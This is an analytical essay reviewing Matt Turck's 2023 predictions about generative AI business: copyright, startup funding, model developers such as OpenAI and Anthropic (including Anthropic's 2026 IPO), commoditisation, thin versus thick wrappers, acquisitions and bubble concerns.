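Other American courts have ruled directly on training and disagreed. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports that two weeks after the Copilot decision, another appeals court upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence, which had infringed copyright by training its legal research service on material from Westlaw, a rival service. A California judge had found that Meta's training on the work of 13 authors was fair use. Turck was right to see copyright as a serious risk, and nearly four years later companies still can't be sure how large it is.

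### What Turck left out about AI safety

Turck put AGI in the name of a box on the map, but he did not discuss what might happen if a company built it. The essay does not cover alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, or the possibility that people could lose control of them. His discussion of the "backlash" covers harms people cause with AI and mistakes AI makes.

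Founders and investors were his main readers, which partly explains the omission. But alignment was not an obscure topic in the industry. Leike, who helped create the classifier Turck praised, led a team working on it. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test the model, including specialists in alignment, cybersecurity and biological risks.

Safety did appear in the follow-up talk, *MAD 2023* (2023), in which Turck and his colleague Kevin Zhang covered ten trends in about 21 minutes. The ninth was "The inevitable backlash: AI ethics & safety". Turck defined the "AI Safety & Security" box on the 2024 map as companies dealing with problems such as hallucination, ethics and regulatory compliance, so "safety" there mostly meant that a business could rely on the product. He put "Will AI kill us all?" in a closing list of topics he had not discussed, along with regulation,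 privacy, ethics and deepfakes.

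## Who was expected to profit: large technology companies, model developers or startups

In 2022 most technology startups struggled to raise money, but investors competed to fund generative AI. Turck thought the field was already "showing some signs of being a mini-bubble", which he attributed to a shortage of the founders investors most wanted, those who had worked at research labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Venture investors believed generative AI might be a platform shift of the kind that comes once every 15 years. With so many bidders, a fund that insisted on a reasonable price would lose the deal. Several companies aiming at AGI raised more than $100 million in their first rounds.

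The number of startups was already growing. Turck counted 20 generative AI companies in the winter 2023 class of Y Combinator, a programme that funds and coaches very young startups. The table gives the main funding rounds he listed for model developers.

| Developer | Best known for | Money raised | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | $10 billion, from Microsoft | January 2023 |
| Anthropic | Claude, a chatbot | $580 million | April 2022 |
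| Inflection AI | Pi, a chatbot | $225 million | May 2022 |
| Cohere | Language models for businesses | $125 million | February 2022 |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion | $101 million, at a $1 billion valuation | October 2022 |

Four of the five rounds date from before ChatGPT, so investors were excited about generative AI before the public was. Anthropic's backers included Sam Bankman-Fried and Caroline Ellison of the crypto group FTX, which collapsed seven months after the investment.

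"Mini" was the right word, because the generative AI rounds on Turck's list, apart from OpenAI's, add up to about $1.4 billion, or 0.6% of the $238 billion he gave for all startup funding in 2022. He listed only the rounds he found noteworthy, but even several times that amount would have been a small share. If this was a bubble, it was in the prices of a few companies, and most of the venture industry's money was elsewhere. Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI was far larger, but Microsoft wanted the technology for its own products and was soon using it in its Bing search engine and Teams office software.

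### Turck's case for each kind of company

Turck thought the large technology companies started with an advantage. He thought AI didn't fit the usual Silicon Valley story, in which a startup with much better technology overtakes a big company that has grown lazy, because Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were "not 'lazy'" and had led much of the research. Google had invented the Transformer and designed its own AI chips, and Meta had created PyTorch, one of the most widely used tools for building models. These companies also had data, computing power, engineers and hundreds of millions of existing customers.

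Turck's essay also gave a reason to doubt the advantage of large technology companies. Google had built a powerful conversational model, LaMDA, by 2021 but let only a small group of people try it, partly because it feared for its reputation. Turck noted that OpenAI, as a startup, could take risks that Microsoft could not. Despite its lead in research, Google was slow to sell the results, and its caution gave OpenAI an opportunity.

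Turck expected the model developers to sell to other businesses, writing that they were "perhaps building the AWS, rather than Uber, of Generative AI". AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rents out computing power that other companies build on, while Uber is an application that smartphones made possible. Turck called the developers' business expensive, though he also cited an estimate by the startup MosaicML that Stable Diffusion could be trained from scratch for under $160,000. It was also unclear how the developers would make money. OpenAI had just begun selling a premium version of ChatGPT, and Stability AI planned to charge customers for custom versions of its models.

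The third group was made up of the many new startups that built products on GPT. Critics called them a "thin layer" on another company's model. Turck saw some truth in this, but he suggested that the startups might be the next generation of software companies. He thought that if they added ways for customers to organise their work and share it with colleagues, they would be neither harder nor easier to displace than other software businesses.

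Turck named three openings for startups. They could apply generative AI to one industry or task, train their own models for non-generative tasks, or supply the tools other companies need to run language models.

### How the model developers fared

The five developers had separated into two groups by the spring of 2024. OpenAI had reached $2 billion in annualized revenue and a valuation of $86 billion, and Anthropic expected to take in $850 million that year. Inflection had given up on staying independent after raising a total of $1.3 billion, and Stability AI's chief executive was in trouble. Turck asked whether "second tier" developers were finding it harder than expected to win customers. He still counted Cohere among the capable teams, but thought only OpenAI and Anthropic had clearly pulled ahead and that France's Mistral might soon join them.

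Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, and the price closed just above $97 that day, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, over a third of Turck's total for all startup funding in 2022. The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Its value briefly passed $2 trillion on the first day, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

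An investor in the "mini-bubble" could have overpaid for nearly every company on Turck's list and still done very well, as long as the investments included Anthropic. One per cent of Anthropic at the offer price was worth $15 billion, about ten times what all the 2022 rounds on the list had raised together. Most funds did not own a share of every company, however, and those that backed only Inflection or Stability AI did much worse.

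Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly four times its revenue for all of 2025, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At that rate it would take in $68 billion a year, so the offer price was about 22 times annualized revenue. Databricks got a higher multiple in August, and startups during the boom got 100 or more. But Anthropic would need another $612 billion of annual revenue to grow tenfold, compared with $9 million for a startup that has $1 million.

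Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous one. It mainly blamed computing power bought under short-term contracts, which costs much more than capacity bought years ahead. It also recorded $2 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Leaving out those charges and the cost of paying staff in shares, its profit margin was 15%, down from 19%.

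The headline loss was far larger but is a poorer measure of the business. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, of which $94 billion was an accounting charge. In the third quarter, most of the loss came from Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As the shares become more valuable, so do the notes, and the company must record the increase as a loss even though it pays no cash.

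Anthropic's spending commitments are a better reason for concern. It has promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months. That first $70 billion is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and it doesn't include staff pay. The company can easily afford the first year with the $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit it had at the end of September, plus the proceeds of the IPO. Paying the other $825 billion will depend on continued growth.

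OpenAI plans to go public in 2027. 董's *顶尖风投谈“AI改变投资逻辑”* reports that partners at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz valued OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX together at $3.5 trillion to $5 trillion in a September 2026 podcast. They included SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, because it now develops AI models too.

### Are models a commodity?

In 2024 Turck saw signs that language models were becoming a commodity, a product that customers buy on price because every supplier's version is much the same. The lead passed from one developer to another every few weeks, free models were catching up, and customers could switch easily. But OpenAI and Anthropic were still growing very quickly. He compared them to the cloud providers, which sell largely interchangeable computing power but keep customers by offering tools and applications around it.

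In 2023 Turck separated the companies that supply models from those that build applications on them. By 2024 he described the model developers as "full stack", meaning that they did both, which was an important revision of the AWS comparison. ChatGPT was already an application, with 100 million users by January 2023 according to Turck's essay. Anthropic now sells Claude Code, a tool for programmers, directly to people who might otherwise use a startup's product. A model developer that was expected to supply infrastructure, as AWS does, may also end up owning an application as successful as Uber.

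According to Anthropic's filing, cheaper new models and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion because customers used the models much more. This is some evidence that competition was pushing prices down, as the commodity argument predicts, though the effect was small compared with the growth in demand.

It could become larger. In *颠覆VC常识！Benchmark合伙人：AI时代的投资估值新模式*, 董 reports an interview with Ev Randle, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, who thinks this depends on whether the best models keep improving. If progress stops and free models reach 95% of their ability, few customers will pay a premium for the rest. If the leading developers can use their models to build much better ones, they can charge a great deal. Randle calls this a question worth trillions of dollars, and Anthropic's commitments make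 sense only if the second scenario is closer to the truth.

### The incumbents as suppliers and shareholders

The incumbents were also business partners of the model developers, which Turck had assumed to be their rivals when he asked whether incumbents would "own the market." By spring 2024 Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, and Google and Amazon had invested in Anthropic. Developers spent much of their money on their investors' cloud services. Turck cited press reports that Anthropic was paying cloud providers more than half of its revenue, and said AI services accounted for six percentage points of the growth of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. An incumbent could therefore profit from AI even when a startup had the better model.

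In 2023 Turck wondered how long it would be before Meta "reverses course" on the metaverse, the virtual worlds it had bet heavily on, and makes fuller use of its AI talent. Meta did so within about a year. By his next essay, it was promoting its Llama models, which outsiders could download and run, and Turck thought it might be undercutting everyone else.

Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon together spent nearly $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to TechNews' *模型已商品化，算力不再是萬靈丹* (2026). That supports Turck's view that these companies would not be slow to respond. He still called incumbents "absolutely not lazy" when discussing the 2025 map on The Joe Reis Show's *The 2025 MAD Landscape w/ Matt Turck*. Spending is a poor measure of success, though, because a company that fears being left behind will also spend heavily.

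Turck underestimated how far a startup could catch up with incumbents by raising money. David George of a16z argues that too much money used to harm young software companies, which hired too many people and lost focus, but that an AI company can spend it on computing power, which directly improves the product. If George is right, investors gave OpenAI and Anthropic one of the main advantages Turck listed for incumbents. George's firm profits when people believe that large investments in AI pay off, but Anthropic's growth is consistent with his argument.

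### From thin layers to thick wrappers

Jasper, whose product writes marketing copy, seemed to confirm the case against startups built as thin layers on other companies' models. It raised $125 million at a $1.5 billion valuation in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which anyone could use to write marketing copy. By 2024 the press was reporting that Jasper was in difficulty after its revenue had grown very fast.

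Turck then refined his argument by distinguishing thin wrappers from "thick" ones. A thick wrapper solves a specific problem, often for one industry, and fits closely into how its customers work. Its developer also does some work on the models, for example by training them further on specialised data. In his 2023 essay, Turck had expected added features to be enough, but he now thought startups needed some technology of their own. He also thought that products with too broad a purpose would end up competing with the largest companies.

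Cursor, a tool for writing software with AI, is the best evidence for this view. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's maker, Anysphere, on 14 August 2026, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*. The price was 40 times Jasper's 2022 valuation. Dotan (2026), in *A16z’s Martin Casado*, called the sale the biggest exit by acquisition of all time. Choosing a single task, as Cursor did, was the first of Turck's three openings.

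But Cursor did not stay independent. According to *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI* (Sunil, 2026), it welcomed the deal because SpaceX's computing power would let it "build stronger models that are also more economical to run". Randle reports that other application companies face the same pressure, and that many now train or adapt models to defend themselves against the large developers. The more an application company builds around a model, the more it needs the resources that model developers have. Cursor's investors made a fortune, but its sale is weaker evidence that an application company can compete on its own.

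Turck's "no more, but also no less" also leaves out a difference in costs between AI products and ordinary software. An extra hour of use costs the maker of an accounting program almost nothing, but each request to an AI product uses computing power that somebody has to pay for. If two companies each charge $100 a month, and one spends $15 on serving a customer while the other spends $15 plus $45 on a model, the first keeps $85 and the second $40, even if their customers are equally loyal. Randle even says that a high profit margin is a bad sign in an AI application, because it suggests that nobody uses the AI. Turck himself raised the problem of these costs in 2024.

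Fast early growth is also a less reliable sign than it used to be. In the a16z podcast, Aram Verdiyan of Accolade Partners, which invests in venture funds, described startups that claim to have gone from nothing to $5 million of annual recurring revenue in a month. They multiply one month's sales by 12, before any customer has had to decide whether to renew. Some of those customers are other startups from the same programme. He guessed that perhaps one in nine such companies has real recurring revenue of a few million dollars.

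Turck's other two openings are harder to judge. The third was supplying tools for language models, which is what OpenRouter does by connecting developers to many companies' models through a single service. OpenRouter and Cursor were sold four days apart, and OpenRouter's sale returned more than 50 times what a16z's team had invested two years earlier. The second opening, models for tasks such as predicting which customers will leave, attracted much less attention. In 2024 Turck complained that people had relabelled this work "traditional AI" overnight, though thousands of companies relied on it.

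### Buying companies or hiring their staff

Turck thought multibillion-dollar acquisitions unlikely in 2023 but allowed for two exceptions. The largest technology companies might pay several billion dollars for an AI lab with little revenue but valuable technology, or a data company such as Databricks or Snowflake might buy an AI platform. Within months, Databricks bought MosaicML, the startup whose cost estimate Turck had cited, for $1.3 billion.

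Consolidation happened in a form Turck hadn't foreseen. In 2024 Microsoft, already an investor in Inflection, hired much of its team without buying the company. When a lab's main asset is its researchers, hiring them gives a company most of what it would get from an acquisition. A list of acquisitions will therefore understate how far the industry is consolidating.

SpaceX had a broadly similar choice with Cursor. In April 2026 it said it had the right to buy the company or to pay $10 billion to work with it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026). It chose to buy, and paid entirely in shares two months after its record-breaking IPO. Turck had predicted that large deals would have to wait until buyers' share prices recovered, and SpaceX's shares were highly valued when it made this deal.

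### A bubble that pays for infrastructure

By 2024 Turck thought the boom felt like a bubble. He attributed this to the amount of money venture funds had left to spend while the rest of technology was depressed, whereas in 2023 he had stressed the shortage of companies to invest in. He also warned about deals in which a startup gives up shares in exchange for computing power. A cloud company might invest $1 billion in a developer that spends it all on the cloud company's services. The cloud company can then report $1 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything.

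In October 2025 Turck and Kabeer took a more favourable view of speculation. Bubbles "can be silly; they also finance railroads", they wrote. Many investors in 19th-century railways lost their money, but the tracks remained useful. The comparison fits power lines and buildings better than AI chips, which newer chips surpass within a few years. Turck and Kabeer thought that revenue was real this time, but that demand would have to grow enormously to justify companies' upfront spending.

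A year later, investors had become much less patient with that spending. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, Cahn (2026) wrote on 30 November that the AI market was "nosediving" because infrastructure spending had reached unsustainable levels and too much of it was circular, a weakness Turck had noticed in 2024. Cahn, who invests in young startups, thought the technology had never been stronger.

On the day Anthropic went public, the main American share indexes fell to seven-month lows on worries about AI. A month earlier, Senator Elizabeth Warren had warned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a letter that the listing could bring volatility and risk into the financial system. Anyone with a brokerage account can now own Anthropic shares, whereas the losses in Turck's mini-bubble would have fallen mostly on venture funds and their backers, who expect most of their investments to fail.
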